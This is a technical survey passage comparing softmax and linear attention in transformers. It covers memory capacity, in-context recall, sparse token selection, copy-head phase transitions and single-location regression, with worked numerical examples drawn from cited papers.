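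For positive s and t, the Riesz weight is twice the smaller of the two, plus ε. As the key grows, the weight rises until the key reaches the query and then stays level. With keys at 1, 2 and 3 and a query at 2, the normalised weights are about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the key at 3 gets as much weight as the matching key. In any set of keys, when the query matches a key between the smallest and the largest, one of those two gets at least as much weight as the match. The matching key therefore gets at most half the total weight, and the squared error for that query is at least one half. Over N keys, the total squared error is at least (N − 2)/2. The lookup still works for two keys if they are far from zero on opposite sides.

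Rux and colleagues prove that a continuous weight function that depends only on the difference between query and key has infinite capacity if it is positive for a perfect match and falls to zero as the two move apart. The Gaussian is one such function. Softmax attention gives the same weights as Gaussian attention when all keys have the same length, because q·k then differs from −|q − k|²/2 only by a constant that cancels in the normalisation. The function exp(−|s − t|) has infinite capacity even in one dimension, which makes fast attention by sorting possible.

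### The limit in recall experiments

The comparison between the number of features and the number of stored pairs goes back to *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021). The paper argued that keys must be orthogonal after the feature map to avoid interference, so storing more pairs than there are features leads to retrieval errors. On longer texts, a linear layer would need to keep some pairs and discard others, so the paper proposed a delta rule for the update.

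Schlag and colleagues tested the limit by showing each model a random sequence of key-value pairs and then asking for the value of one key. The keys had 64 entries, the values were orthonormal, and the training loss was the squared error of the retrieved vector. The number of pairs rose from 20 to 600 in steps of 20. With elu + 1, which has 64 features, errors began to accumulate at about 60 pairs. Their own feature map multiplies pairs of rectified entries to obtain 128, 256 or 384 features, and its errors began when the number of pairs was near the number of features.

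The number of features does not explain two other results in the experiment. FAVOR+, which approximates the exponential with random features, never reached zero loss, even with 512 of them. Softmax performed best but had difficulty converging fully with more than 500 keys, although the theory sets no such limit.

Rux and colleagues proved that the loss in this experiment equals, up to a constant factor, the squared distance between the attention matrix and the identity, so the test measures the capacity their theorem describes. In their own version, every finite feature map reached a loss of roughly zero with fewer keys than features and stayed clearly above zero with more. They also tried a sum of Riesz kernels over 64 coordinates. In theory it can distinguish at least 128 keys, but the proof doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find suitable ones, and training failed at around 40.

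When there are no more tokens than features, the limit should make no difference. Rux and colleagues tested this with an image classifier whose sequences had 64 tokens and whose heads had 64 dimensions. The other versions, trained to imitate a softmax model with 96.57% accuracy, all came within one percentage point of it. On long documents, capacity was not the only factor. In a document-retrieval test at 8,192 tokens, where a perfect ranking scores 1, softmax scored 0.883. With 64 features each, elu + 1 scored 0.794 and ReLU scored 0.556. A map made of sines and cosines scored 0.851 with 128 features, while Schlag and colleagues' map scored 0.823 with 384.

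*MHLA* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the rank of attention matrices in trained vision models. In linear attention, the rank never exceeded the head dimension, which was at most 72, and the weights were more spread out than in softmax. A limit on rank does not by itself make weights flat, although the paper treats the two findings as signs of a single failure. In the example of 128 tokens that share 64 keys, the rank is at its limit and each query still attends to only two tokens.

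Linear attention does better on a test that takes the best match as the answer. In *Direct access attention*, Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer models to recall pairs drawn from 512 entities. By their count, linear attention could keep 264 pairs apart, 12 in each of 22 heads. With 512 pairs in the prompt, it named the right entity 34% of the time, compared with 0.2% expected from guessing and 100% for softmax.

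### Exponential storage in Hopfield networks

In *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) used a different method and found a much larger capacity for softmax. A Hopfield network is a memory that recovers a stored pattern from a noisy version by repeating an update until the result stops changing. In their version, the update scores the current vector against every stored pattern, applies softmax to the scores and returns the average of the patterns under those weights. This is a step of softmax attention in which each stored pattern is both key and value.

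Ramsauer and colleagues count a pattern as stored if it has a sphere around it in which every starting point leads to the same fixed point. The spheres of different patterns must not overlap. For random patterns of equal length, they prove that with probability 1 − p, the network can store at least

N = √p · c^((d − 1)/4)

patterns, where c depends on the length of the patterns, the inverse temperature, d and p. The number grows exponentially with the dimension, but the guarantee can be weak in small examples. With p = 0.001, the paper gives c = 3.15 for 20 dimensions and c = 1.37 for 75 dimensions, which works out to about 7 and 11 patterns, fewer than the number of dimensions. At 64 dimensions, the settings of the 20-dimensional example guarantee about 1.7 million. The patterns then have a length of about 24, so an inverse temperature of 1 has the same effect as one of 567 on unit vectors.

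The exponential growth comes from the score gap. Ramsauer and colleagues define the separation of a pattern as its inner product with itself minus its highest inner product with any other pattern. The retrieval error shrinks exponentially as the separation grows, while its bound depends on the number of patterns, N, only through a factor of N − 1. If several patterns are close together and far from the rest, the network settles near their average, so softmax also blends keys it cannot separate.

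### Different definitions of capacity

A memory's capacity can depend on the criterion used to measure it. Ramsauer and colleagues list several results for the classical Hopfield network, which has binary patterns and no softmax. With 1,000 dimensions, the network stores 1,000 uncorrelated patterns without error. If the patterns are random, it stores about 36 when all of them must be stable and about 138 when small errors are acceptable.

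Linear attention shows a similar spread. If the values are orthonormal and the decoder picks the best match, lookup works with any number of distinct unit keys, even in the plane, because only the matching key has an inner product of 1 with the query. But N orthonormal values must each have at least N entries, so the state would have to grow with the list. In a state of fixed size d × d, the values overlap too once there are more than d of them.

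With random keys and values, the match between the output and a wrong value is then a sum of about N small products, each with a variance of 1/d². The largest of N such sums is about √(2N ln N)/d. It has to stay below the signal of 1, so N ln N must be less than d²/2. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) proves that this is the exact threshold for large d, even with the best matrix for the data. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derives the same threshold by another method. For d = 64, the threshold is about 350 pairs. With plain addition and random keys, the crosstalk energy at 350 pairs would be more than five times the signal. The threshold depends on d², the number of entries in the state, rather than on the length of a key.

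The table compares the definitions for keys with 64 entries, no extra features and, where the values matter, a state of 64 × 64.

| Criterion | Keys | Pairs in linear attention | Pairs in softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights can approach the identity | Best possible, any length | 64 | No limit |
| Signal energy at least equals noise energy | Random Gaussian | About 64 | About 1.2 million |
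| Signal energy exceeds noise energy | Unit length, smallest possible overlap | 127 | About 1,100 at inverse temperature 4 |
| Right value is the best match | Random | About 350 | Not limited by a state |

The third row uses formulas from *Kernelized Linear Attention* (Ghriss and Chakraborty, 2026), which finds that the signal in linear attention is stronger than the noise only below 2d pairs. Squaring the inner products raises this limit to the order of d² but requires a larger state. For softmax, the limit is finite at any fixed temperature and grows exponentially with the inverse temperature.

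Even this criterion does not require sharp attention. At 1,100 keys and an inverse temperature of 4, the matching key has 33 times the weight of each competitor but only 3% of the total. Its signal still equals the noise because the other values point in unrelated directions and largely cancel. If the values were all numbers of the same sign, they would not cancel, and the output would be close to a plain average.

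## In-context recall with orthonormal embeddings

Linear attention can recall as well as softmax attention if its keys are orthogonal and the model only has to predict the right word. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang prove this for a task in which the prompt ends with a trigger word that appeared earlier, and the model has to predict the word that followed it. For example, if a text contains "to Bob" and ends with "to", the answer is "Bob".

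Linear, ReLU and softmax attention can all get arbitrarily close to the Bayes-optimal loss on this task, the lowest average loss any predictor can achieve. (ReLU attention uses scores as weights, like raw linear attention, but sets negative scores to zero.) The result depends on orthonormal embeddings, prompts without competing pairs, and the softmax that turns logits into probabilities after the attention layer.

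### How the construction works

Every word a in a vocabulary of V words has two embeddings, E(a) and Ẽ(a). A token's vector is the sum of E for the word itself and Ẽ for the word before it, so "Bob" after "to" enters the layer as E(Bob) + Ẽ(to). All 2V embeddings have length 1, and any two are orthogonal.

The score of token xᵢ for the last token x_N is x_NᵀWxᵢ, where a single matrix W does the work of the query and key matrices. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang set

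W = Σ λ_a E(a)Ẽ(a)ᵀ

where the sum runs over the trigger words and each λ_a is a learned positive number. If the prompt ends with the trigger q, only the term for q survives the multiplication by x_N. Its other factor, Ẽ(q), has an inner product of 1 with every token that comes right after q and 0 with all other tokens. The score is therefore λ_q after the trigger and exactly zero everywhere else.

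The layer adds up the token vectors with these scores as weights. If the answer y followed the trigger C times, the sum is λ_q·C·(E(y) + Ẽ(q)). The output matrix compares this sum with E of every word, which gives y a logit of λ_q·C and all other words a logit of 0. The probability of the right answer is then

p = exp(λ_q·C) / (exp(λ_q·C) + V − 1)

With 60 words and one occurrence, a probability of 99% requires a λ of 8.7. With two occurrences, half of that is enough.

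Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang start every λ at 0 and train with normalised gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its length before each step. Every λ then grows by a constant amount per step, and the loss falls exponentially towards zero. The trained model also recalls words that were never answers in training, because its scores depend only on the preceding word.

A noisy version of the task adds a generic word τ, like "the" in "to the", which can also follow the trigger. The correct next word is τ with probability α and y otherwise, so even the best possible prediction has a loss of 0.50 when α = 0.2. For a single trigger word, the construction subtracts λE(q)E(τ)ᵀ from W, so that τ after the trigger scores λ − λ = 0 and attention picks up only y. The feed-forward layer then gives τ a logit of λC + ln(α/(1 − α)). The logits of τ and y differ by ln(α/(1 − α)) at any count, so the final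 softmax gives them probabilities that approach α and 1 − α as λ grows.

### Softmax attention on the same task

Softmax weights add up to 1, so softmax attention cannot raise the answer's logit just by enlarging W. In experiments with 60 words, prompts of 256 tokens and 128 dimensions, the softmax models that used the hand-built matrices did not reach zero loss. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang attribute this to the limited range of the weights. If nothing scales the output, even one-hot attention gives the answer a logit of only 1, which makes the answer's probability among 60 words 4.4%. Multiplying the attention output by a learned number removes the limit. A softmax model that trained all its matrices freely reached zero loss, provided its feed-forward layer received the attention output.

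With such a multiplier, softmax attention does not have to be one-hot, just as in the phone list. If the answer appears once among 256 tokens and another word appears ten times, the score gap only has to exceed ln 10, or 2.3. Giving the answer half the weight would take a gap of 5.5.

Models could reach the optimal loss without learning the general rule. Freely trained models with linear, ReLU or softmax attention all failed on answer words they had not seen as answers in training, and their loss on these words grew during training. Training only W, with the other matrices fixed by hand, did not make the models generalise either. Only models that kept the whole hand-built structure and learned just its scale factors generalised. The proof shows that all three kinds of attention can express the rule, but ordinary gradient descent found other solutions.

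### Which assumptions remove the gap

Orthonormal embeddings require a large dimension. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang note that the dimension must be at least V. It must actually be at least 2V, because the two families of embeddings are also orthogonal to each other. With 60 words, they need 120 dimensions and use 128. The smallest GPT-2 model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens but only 768 embedding dimensions, so most of its embeddings can't be orthogonal to all the others.

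In the noiseless task, only one word ever follows the trigger, and no other trigger word has a follower in the prompt. With orthonormal embeddings, the linear construction could also handle prompts with other triggers, because their followers would score zero. For example, it would correctly answer "A 2 B 8 C 4 B?" with 8. If two different words followed the same trigger, each would get a logit proportional to its count, so the construction would predict the more frequent one.

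The softmax over the vocabulary matters because the layer's output grows with the number of times the answer follows the trigger. This growth does no harm when the model picks a word, since a larger logit only raises the probability of the right word. Suppose instead that the layer has to return the vector E(y) itself, with squared error as the loss, and that the answer follows the trigger once in half of the prompts and three times in the other half. The best fixed λ is 0.4, so the layer returns 0.4 E(y) in the first case and 1.2 E(y) in the second. Softmax attention with a large score gap returns nearly E(y) in both cases, because it divides by the total weight. In single-location regression, where the output is a number, this kind of scaling error adds directly to the loss.

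### What a small overlap does

Now suppose the preceding-word embeddings Ẽ of any two different words have inner product 0.1, and everything else stays orthonormal. A token that does not follow the trigger then scores 0.1λ instead of 0. Another word that appears m times in the prompt gets a logit of 0.1λm, compared with λ for an answer that followed the trigger once. Raising λ doesn't help, because it multiplies both logits.

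The table assumes that 50 other words appear equally often. For softmax, λ is 10, which makes the score gap 9.

| Other tokens in the prompt | Linear: logit of each other word, relative to the answer | Linear: total weight on other tokens, relative to the answer | Softmax: logit of each other word, relative to the answer | Softmax: weight on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.5 | 25 | 0.0006 | 0.97 |
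| 500 | 1 | 50 | 0.0012 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 100 | 0.0025 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.45 |

At 500 tokens, linear attention gives the answer and all 50 other words the same logit, and on longer prompts it outputs a wrong word. The total crosstalk grows in proportion to prompt length. With softmax attention, the answer also loses weight to the other tokens, but at 10,000 tokens its logit is still 40 times that of any other word.

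Equal overlaps are an unfavourable case, because overlaps with random signs partly cancel. Their typical size in d dimensions is 1/√d, so m occurrences of a word after different predecessors give it a logit of about √(m/d) relative to the answer's. With 128 dimensions and 20 occurrences, this is 0.40. The crosstalk on each word then grows with the square root of the prompt's length.

As with two overlapping keys in a plane, exact recall is still possible without orthonormality as long as no embedding is a linear combination of the others. W then contains, in place of each Ẽ(q), a vector whose inner product is 1 with Ẽ(q) and 0 with every other embedding. The construction therefore strictly requires only a large enough dimension, and orthonormality mainly simplifies the proof.

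Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, study training with random embeddings, which overlap. Their one-layer model must find one informative token in a sequence and map it to a label. Each token's label is the same in every sequence, so the model stores the labels in its parameters and uses the prompt only to find the token. They derive how many associations the model can store in the early phase of gradient descent. This capacity depends multiplicatively on the number of training samples, the embedding dimension and the sequence length, so the amount of data needed depends on the dimension and the length. A lower bound shows that this dependence comes from the statistical problem itself, not from their training method. Proofs that assume orthogonal embeddings or unlimited data do not capture this dependence.

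### Selecting a few tokens instead of one

Many tasks need several tokens from the prompt, so attention has to concentrate on a small group rather than a single token. This requirement is relaxed sparsity, although theory papers usually use a name for the task instead, such as "sparse averaging", "sparse token selection" or "sparse retrieval".

Sanford and colleagues introduced sparse averaging, a task in which the input specifies which tokens to average. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) simplifies it to one query per sequence. The input has N tokens, each a vector of d random numbers, and a list of s positions. The output is the average of the tokens at those positions.

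The model finds the listed positions through position codes, vectors that identify each place in the sequence. If the codes are orthonormal, they need N dimensions. Linear attention can then solve the task exactly by using the sum of the codes for the s listed positions as the query. The query's score is 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere, so dividing the output by s gives the average.

With softmax, shorter codes are enough. Wang and colleagues use codes whose inner products with one another are at most δ, which takes about s·log(N)/δ² dimensions. They choose the query so that its score is exactly 1 at every listed position and at most δ/(1 − 2δ) elsewhere. For δ = 0.1, the listed positions therefore score at least 0.875 higher than the others. With 1,000 tokens and four listed positions, multiplying the scores by 11.6 puts at least 99% of the weight on those four.

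Raw linear attention would give weight to the tokens with small scores. If all 996 other tokens had the highest score that this bound allows, 0.125, the energy of the crosstalk would be about four times that of the correct average. No other choice of short codes would make linear attention exact for every list, because the required weights have rank N. Linear attention therefore still needs at least N dimensions to be exact when the target is a few tokens instead of one.

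Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent on a one-layer softmax transformer converges to a solution to this task. The model also generalises to longer sequences if it draws new random position codes throughout training and testing. In their experiments, fixed codes left an error on longer sequences. With a finite score gap, the trained model's attention still disperses on long enough prompts.

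They rule out only fully connected networks, whose first layer would need a number of neurons at least proportional to N·d. The proof does not cover linear attention. Sanford and colleagues' earlier bound on recurrent networks is more relevant, because a linear attention layer that reads a sequence into a fixed-size state is a recurrent network. According to Wang and colleagues, recurrent networks need memory that grows polynomially with input length, while a one-layer transformer needs a width that grows only logarithmically.

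In these tasks, the query specifies which positions matter. In *A Mechanism for Sample-Efficient In-Context Learning for Sparse Retrieval Tasks* (Abernethy, Marinov and colleagues, 2023), the model has to infer them from examples. Given 3 7 2 → 7 and 5 1 9 → 1, it should infer that the answer is the second number and complete 4 8 6 with 8. In general, the answer is the sum of s of the m numbers, at positions that stay the same throughout the prompt.

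Their mechanism compares every input number with the answer, gives weight to the positions that could explain it, adds up the weights over the examples and selects the position with the most weight. Abernethy and colleagues prove that a transformer with a number of layers proportional to m can do this. It needs on the order of s·log(m/ε)/ε examples to bring the expected error below 2ε. The guarantee again assumes nearly orthogonal embeddings, here for numbers at least ε apart. The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist and does not compare softmax with linear attention. In experiments, trained transformers solved such tasks, with attention patterns that matched the main steps of the mechanism.

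### Softmax as an approximate maximum

Softmax can only approximate the maximum needed to choose the position with the most weight. By the score-gap formula for a single lookup, if a token's score exceeds those of its m competitors by ln(m/δ), the competitors together receive less than δ of the weight. Proofs can therefore replace softmax with an exact maximum as long as the model can produce scores of order log(m/error). Softmax divides the weight equally among tokens tied for the highest score, so the same argument covers averages over a few tokens.

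This argument assumes that there is a gap to enlarge and does not show whether training finds it. Results on max-margin token selection address training. Tarzanagh and colleagues connected attention to the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible margin. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang summarise the result as showing that gradient descent on softmax attention converges to a max-margin separator that picks out locally optimal tokens, which are better than their closest competitors but not necessarily the best overall.

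For example, suppose that the token to select has the key (1, 0) and the two others have the keys (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The separator is then (0.5, −0.5), the shortest query that scores the first key at least 1 higher than both others. As training lengthens the query in this direction, the gap grows, and at ten times the length softmax puts 0.9999 of the weight on the first token. In raw linear attention, a longer query only rescales the weights. According to Wang and colleagues, the proof that training reaches the global optimum needs strong assumptions. Softmax training tends to converge to one token, just as it tends to produce the polarisation that Varre and colleagues found, but the task may not require either.

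Since trained weights never quite become one-hot, a soft measure of sparsity is useful. One such measure divides the sum of the weights by the square root of the sum of their squares. It equals 1 for one-hot weights and √k if k tokens share the weight equally. But it can make attention look more concentrated than it is. If one token holds half the weight and 1,000 others share the rest equally, the measure is about 2, as it is when four tokens share the weight equally.

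### How a copy head learns to select

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examines how sharp selection develops with more training data. It studies the copy head, the earlier of the two heads in the induction mechanism. The trigger-word construction replaces this head with hand-built embeddings. In the paper's task, a single attention layer reads a sequence of random tokens and must output the previous token at every position.

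They use a Bayesian method to calculate which attention pattern is most probable given P training sequences. The probability depends on how well the pattern fits the data and how many parameter settings produce it. By symmetry, they reduce the pattern to a mixture of two components, one that attends equally to all tokens and one that attends only to the preceding token.

For softmax attention, the theory predicts that the best attention pattern changes abruptly at a critical amount of data, here about 300 sequences. Uniform attention is best below this amount, and a separate pattern that copies is best above it. At the critical amount, the two are equally good. Physicists call such a jump a first-order phase transition.

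The shape of the exponential helps explain the jump. In a sequence of 25 tokens, which Lavie and colleagues use in some of their experiments, a score gap of 1 raises the weight on the correct token only from 0.04 to 0.10, and reaching 0.5 takes a gap of 3.2. The prior's penalty grows with the square of the gap. Small steps towards copying therefore bring little benefit, and the benefit of a large step outweighs the penalty only when there is enough data.

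Linear attention also has a phase transition, but it is second-order. With very little data, the attention layer contributes nothing. At about 23 sequences in the theory, equal attention to all tokens starts to grow continuously from zero. Copying appears from about 300 sequences and gradually replaces averaging, with no further phase transition. At 800 sequences, the linear layer also attends mainly to the preceding token.

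Linear attention can learn this sharp pattern because the theory takes the vector dimension to infinity, which makes the position codes effectively orthogonal. The comparison therefore isolates how selection emerges and leaves out crosstalk.

Softmax attention should need less data than linear attention on long sequences. For a fixed vocabulary, the critical amount of data grows with sequence length N as N·(ln N)² for softmax and as N^(3/2) for copying in linear attention. By these rates alone, going from 25 to 100 tokens multiplies the requirement by about eight in both cases, and the two differ clearly only at much greater lengths.

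Lavie and colleagues checked the predictions by training models with Adam, a standard optimiser, and by sampling from the Bayesian distribution. The results from both methods agreed closely with the theory. Every softmax training run reached the optimum. Some linear runs ended in worse solutions, and the comparison with the theory excludes them.

They conclude that measurable changes precede copying in linear attention but not in softmax models. However, they derive the transition as a function of the amount of training data, so it compares separately trained models and does not directly predict what happens during a single run. Their task also gives the right output at every position, while language models learn to copy as a by-product of predicting the next word. In a two-layer model, how useful a copy head is would also depend on whether the induction head after it had formed, which could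 change the type of transition.

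## Single-location regression, where one token decides the answer

Duranthon and colleagues study a simple task called single-location regression. The input is a sequence of L random vectors, or tokens. One token determines the label, and its position varies from sequence to sequence. The model must predict the label with the smallest possible squared error. Because the output is a number, no later step can pick the right value out of a blend of several.

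*Attention Layers Provably Solve Single-Location Regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) introduced the task as a simplified version of a common situation in language. In the paper's example, a model reads a question and its answer and has to judge whether the answer is positive or negative. Emotional words in the question don't affect the result, and changing a single word in the answer reverses it.

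The model has to learn two hidden directions, k* and v*, which are the same in every sequence. A token's projection onto k* helps show whether the token is relevant, and the relevant token's projection onto v* is the label. For ordinary tokens, both projections are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A model that always predicts 0 therefore has an average squared error, or risk, of 1.

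Duranthon and colleagues use two versions of the task:

- In the spiked version, the relevant token's projection onto k* is higher by √ν on average, where ν is the signal strength. With ν = 10, it averages 3.16, while the other tokens' projections average 0.
- In the maximum version, all tokens come from the same distribution. The probability that a token is the relevant one is proportional to the exponential of ν times its projection onto k*. As ν goes to infinity, the relevant token is always the one with the largest projection.

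The attention model has a single head with two learned vectors, k and v. It uses k to compute a score for each token and v to compute the token's value, then turns the scores into weights and outputs the weighted sum of the values.

### Why softmax reaches the lowest possible risk

Even a model that knows both directions can't always tell which token is relevant, because an ordinary token may happen to have a larger projection. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of the tokens' values, weighted by the probability that each token is the relevant one. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities. In the spiked version, a projection of χ is exp(√ν·χ − ν/2) times as likely for the relevant token as for an ordinary one. The constant cancels, which leaves

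P(token i is relevant) = exp(√ν·χᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(√ν·χⱼ)

This is a softmax of the projections with inverse temperature √ν. A softmax head with k = √ν·k* and v = v* therefore computes the best possible prediction and achieves the Bayes risk. In the maximum version, the probabilities are a softmax with inverse temperature ν by definition.

The best weights are not always sharp. With ν = 0, the projections carry no information about the position, so the best weights are all equal. With ten tokens and ν = 10, the Bayes risk is about 0.11. One-hot attention to the token with the largest projection would pick the wrong token 7.6% of the time. Each mistake replaces the label with an unrelated number, which adds 2 to the loss on average, so the risk would be 0.15.

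### The risk of linear attention

Linear attention here has the unnormalised weight 1 + score, which can do everything the raw score can, because large scores make the constant negligible. In the spiked version, its lowest risk is

1 − (L + ν(L − 1)) / (L² + ν(L − 1))

which simplifies to L(L − 1) / (L² + ν(L − 1)). For L = 10 and ν = 10, this is 90/190, or 0.47.

At the optimum, the relevant token has an average weight of only 0.53. The weights on the other nine tokens average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and many are negative. About half of the risk comes from the relevant token's weight falling short of 1, and the other half comes from crosstalk. Scaling up all the weights would reduce the first part but increase the second.

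The table compares this formula with a numerical calculation of the Bayes risk, which softmax attains.

| Tokens L | Signal strength ν | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.09 | about 10⁻¹¹ |
| 100 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | about 10⁻¹⁰ |

As the signal strength ν grows, the risk falls roughly as 1/ν for linear attention and exponentially for softmax. To reach a risk of 0.01 with ten tokens, linear attention needs a ν of about 990 and softmax about 20.

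On long sequences, the linear risk is close to L/(L + ν), so it is small only when ν is much larger than L. For softmax, the relevant token only has to stand out from the largest of the other projections, which is around √(2 ln L). This requires ν to be above about 2 ln L, or 9.2 for 100 tokens and 18.4 for 10,000. The score gap required in a single lookup shows the same contrast. *Understanding Softmax Attention Layers* (Dohmatob, 2025) analyses softmax on this task using ideas from the random energy model in statistical physics, which also sums exponentials of random numbers.

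In the maximum version with infinite ν, the lowest risk of linear attention is

1 − (1 + f(L)²) / L

where f(L) is the expected maximum of L standard normal numbers. It is 1.54 for ten tokens and 2.51 for 100, so the risk is 0.66 and 0.93. At 1,000 tokens it is 0.99, hardly better than always predicting 0. The largest of 100 projections averages 2.5 and the second largest 2.1, so weights that grow in proportion to the projection barely separate them. Softmax has a risk of 0 at every length, but only in the limit of an infinite inverse temperature, because the top two projections can be arbitrarily close.

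### Separating normalisation from growth

Duranthon and colleagues test the effects of normalisation and exponential growth separately.

To see the effect of normalisation, suppose ν = 0 and sequences have one, two or three tokens with equal probability. Softmax gives each token a weight of 1/L, which is the best choice at every length, and its average risk is 0.39. Unnormalised linear attention has to use the same weight at every length, and the best fixed weight, 1/2, gives an average risk of 0.50. If every sequence had exactly two tokens, both would have a risk of 0.50.

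In this example, varying the length leaves the risk of linear attention unchanged and lets softmax do better. In the maximum version, varying the length raises the risk of linear attention with infinite ν, from 0.34 for sequences of two tokens to 0.39 for lengths from one to three.

They then computed the lowest risk numerically for two other weight functions. The first is an S-shaped function based on the error function, with a learned threshold and weights between 0 and 2. It can give tokens with low projections a weight near 0, but each weight depends only on its own token, so if two tokens pass the threshold, the output includes both in full. The second is softplus, log(1 + eˣ), divided by its sum over all tokens. Softplus is nearly flat for negative scores and grows almost linearly for positive ones.

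Both functions had risks between those of linear attention and softmax. The error function did worse when the sequence length varied, while normalised softplus did not. But softplus fell further behind softmax on longer sequences because it grows too slowly to suppress the irrelevant tokens. Making its scores larger doesn't help, because softplus is close to ReLU for large scores, so a token with a projection of 1 still gets about a third of the weight of a token with a projection of 3. Softmax is normalised, so it handles varying lengths, and it also grows fast enough to suppress irrelevant tokens.

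A strong enough signal makes both less important. In the original task of Marion and colleagues, the relevant token's average projection grows with the square root of the dimension. For 400 dimensions it is 14, far above what an ordinary token is likely to reach. They replace softmax with an error function applied to each token separately, without normalisation, and prove that the resulting model's risk approaches the Bayes risk as the dimension grows, provided the sequence length is much smaller than the dimension.

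With ten tokens, 400 dimensions and the settings of one of their experiments, their formula gives a risk of 0.10, compared with 0.47 for the best linear regression and 0.50 for always predicting 0. This regression has a separate coefficient for every entry of every token, so it can't adapt when the token that decides the answer changes position. That makes it a much weaker baseline than linear attention, whose weights depend on the tokens. In the spiked version with ten tokens, a projection of 14 corresponds to ν = 200, and linear attention has a risk of only 0.05.

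### Learning from limited data

All these risks apply when training has found the best parameters. To study training on a limited number of sequences, Duranthon and colleagues let the number of sequences and the token dimension grow together at a fixed ratio α. They predict the test risk with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that often gives correct results but doesn't prove them. It reduces the problem to equations for six numbers, including some that measure how well k and v align with the hidden directions.

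Models trained from random starting points, with regularisation tuned separately for each type of attention, matched the predictions very closely. Softmax had a lower test risk than linear attention in every setting tested. With limited data, softmax no longer reaches the best possible risk, but the difference shrinks as α grows. These experiments used sequences of only three tokens, so the evidence for softmax's advantage on long sequences comes from the results for unlimited data.

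In a few cases, mainly with weak signals and little regularisation, the results of training from a random start did not match the prediction. For softmax in the maximum version, the results did match when training started from the true directions, so the optimiser had failed to find a better solution from the random start.

For a range of α, the data contain enough information but the best known efficient methods cannot use it. With noiseless labels, more than one training sequence per dimension is enough in principle to recover v* exactly. Known efficient methods need more, and the amount they need increases with the sequence length and decreases with the signal strength. Even with ν = 0, a model can learn v* from the labels, because the relevant token is likely to be the one whose predicted value is closest to the label. At test time it has no label to compare with, so it can only average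 over the tokens.

The linear risks also depend on a restriction, since Duranthon and colleagues minimise only over parameters in which k has no overlap with v*, v has none with k*, and k and v have none with each other. The restriction doesn't raise the minimum risk for softmax, because the restricted set contains a solution with the Bayes risk. For linear attention, they prove that the best restricted solution is unique and check numerically that no small change to it, inside or outside the restricted set, lowers the risk. Other local minima exist in which k and v have swapped roles, but those they found at ten tokens had higher risks. Random starting points in high dimensions lie close to the restricted set, and in simulations training stayed near it. A better linear solution outside the set is therefore unlikely, but they have not ruled it out.

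### How far the task favours softmax

The proof that softmax is optimal requires the true probabilities to already be a softmax of the projections, meaning that the ratio of any two tokens' probabilities is the exponential of a multiple of the difference between their projections. The maximum version assumes this directly. In the spiked version, it follows because the tokens are Gaussian and differ only in their mean. If the relevant token also had a different variance, as the task of Marion and colleagues allows, the probabilities would also depend on the tokens' squared lengths, and a softmax of the projections would no longer be exactly optimal.

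*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) changes the task so that the direction marking the relevant token varies between sequences. The model must output the relevant token itself, and it averages the outputs of several softmax heads. Suppose the direction is either k* or its opposite, with equal probability, and the model has one head for each. If the signal is strong, the correct head selects the relevant token. The other head's weights must also sum to 1, so it selects an ordinary token that happens to point the other way, and half of the output is noise. Scaling the heads by fixed amounts doesn't help, because the correct head changes from sequence to sequence.

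Sagitova and colleagues prove that the error of ordinary softmax attention stays above a positive bound in such cases. The true probabilities are now ratios of sums of exponentials, with one term for each possible direction. A variant they call Bayes-softmax has the same form. It adds up the exponentials from all heads and divides by a common total, so a head that detects no signal contributes little. With one head per possible direction, it attains the Bayes risk. A simpler variant adds a learned constant to each head's denominator, which also lets the head produce a small output. Both variants outperform standard softmax in a test with handwritten digits as the signal.

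So softmax is exactly optimal here because of how the task is designed, and a modest change to the task removes that optimality. The comparison with linear attention depends less on that design, because slowly growing weights hurt performance on long sequences even if the true probabilities are not exactly a softmax.

Another simplification is that the model has no learned query, only the fixed vector k. According to Marion and colleagues, this corresponds to the output at a special classification token that some models place at the start of a text. If the query never changes, softmax attention doesn't need a cache, because a model can compute each token's exponential weight as the token arrives and keep running totals of the weighted values and the weights. The task therefore shows the benefit of exponential weights and normalisation, but does not show that a fixed-size state is too small.

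*Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (Gabet, Boursier and Boyer, 2026) studies a task in which the query does vary. The prompt contains infinitely many tokens from several Gaussian clusters, and the query is a noisy point that the model has to denoise. The best method estimates which cluster the point came from and moves it towards that cluster's centre. Two softmax heads can do this exactly. Linear attention combines the clusters in fixed proportions whatever the query is, and Gabet and colleagues prove that it can't approach the optimal error with any number of heads. If all tokens come from a single Gaussian, however, there is no cluster to select, and softmax attention also becomes a linear function of the query, plus a constant.

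Their best denoiser again contains a softmax, this time over clusters, so the task has the same built-in match to softmax attention. It also shows that selection can be sharp among groups even when no single token has a large weight.

### Detecting a weak signal

*High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2026) studies detection instead of regression. Negative examples contain only noise, while positive examples contain a weak signal of strength θ in a few tokens at random positions, like a small lesion in a few patches of a medical scan.

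They prove that a softmax attention classifier can reach zero error in the limit of long sequences if θ grows as log L, whereas linear classifiers need θ to grow faster than √L. With one signal token among 10,000 and both classes equally common, averaging all tokens before classifying gives an error of 48% at θ = 10 and 31% at θ = 100.

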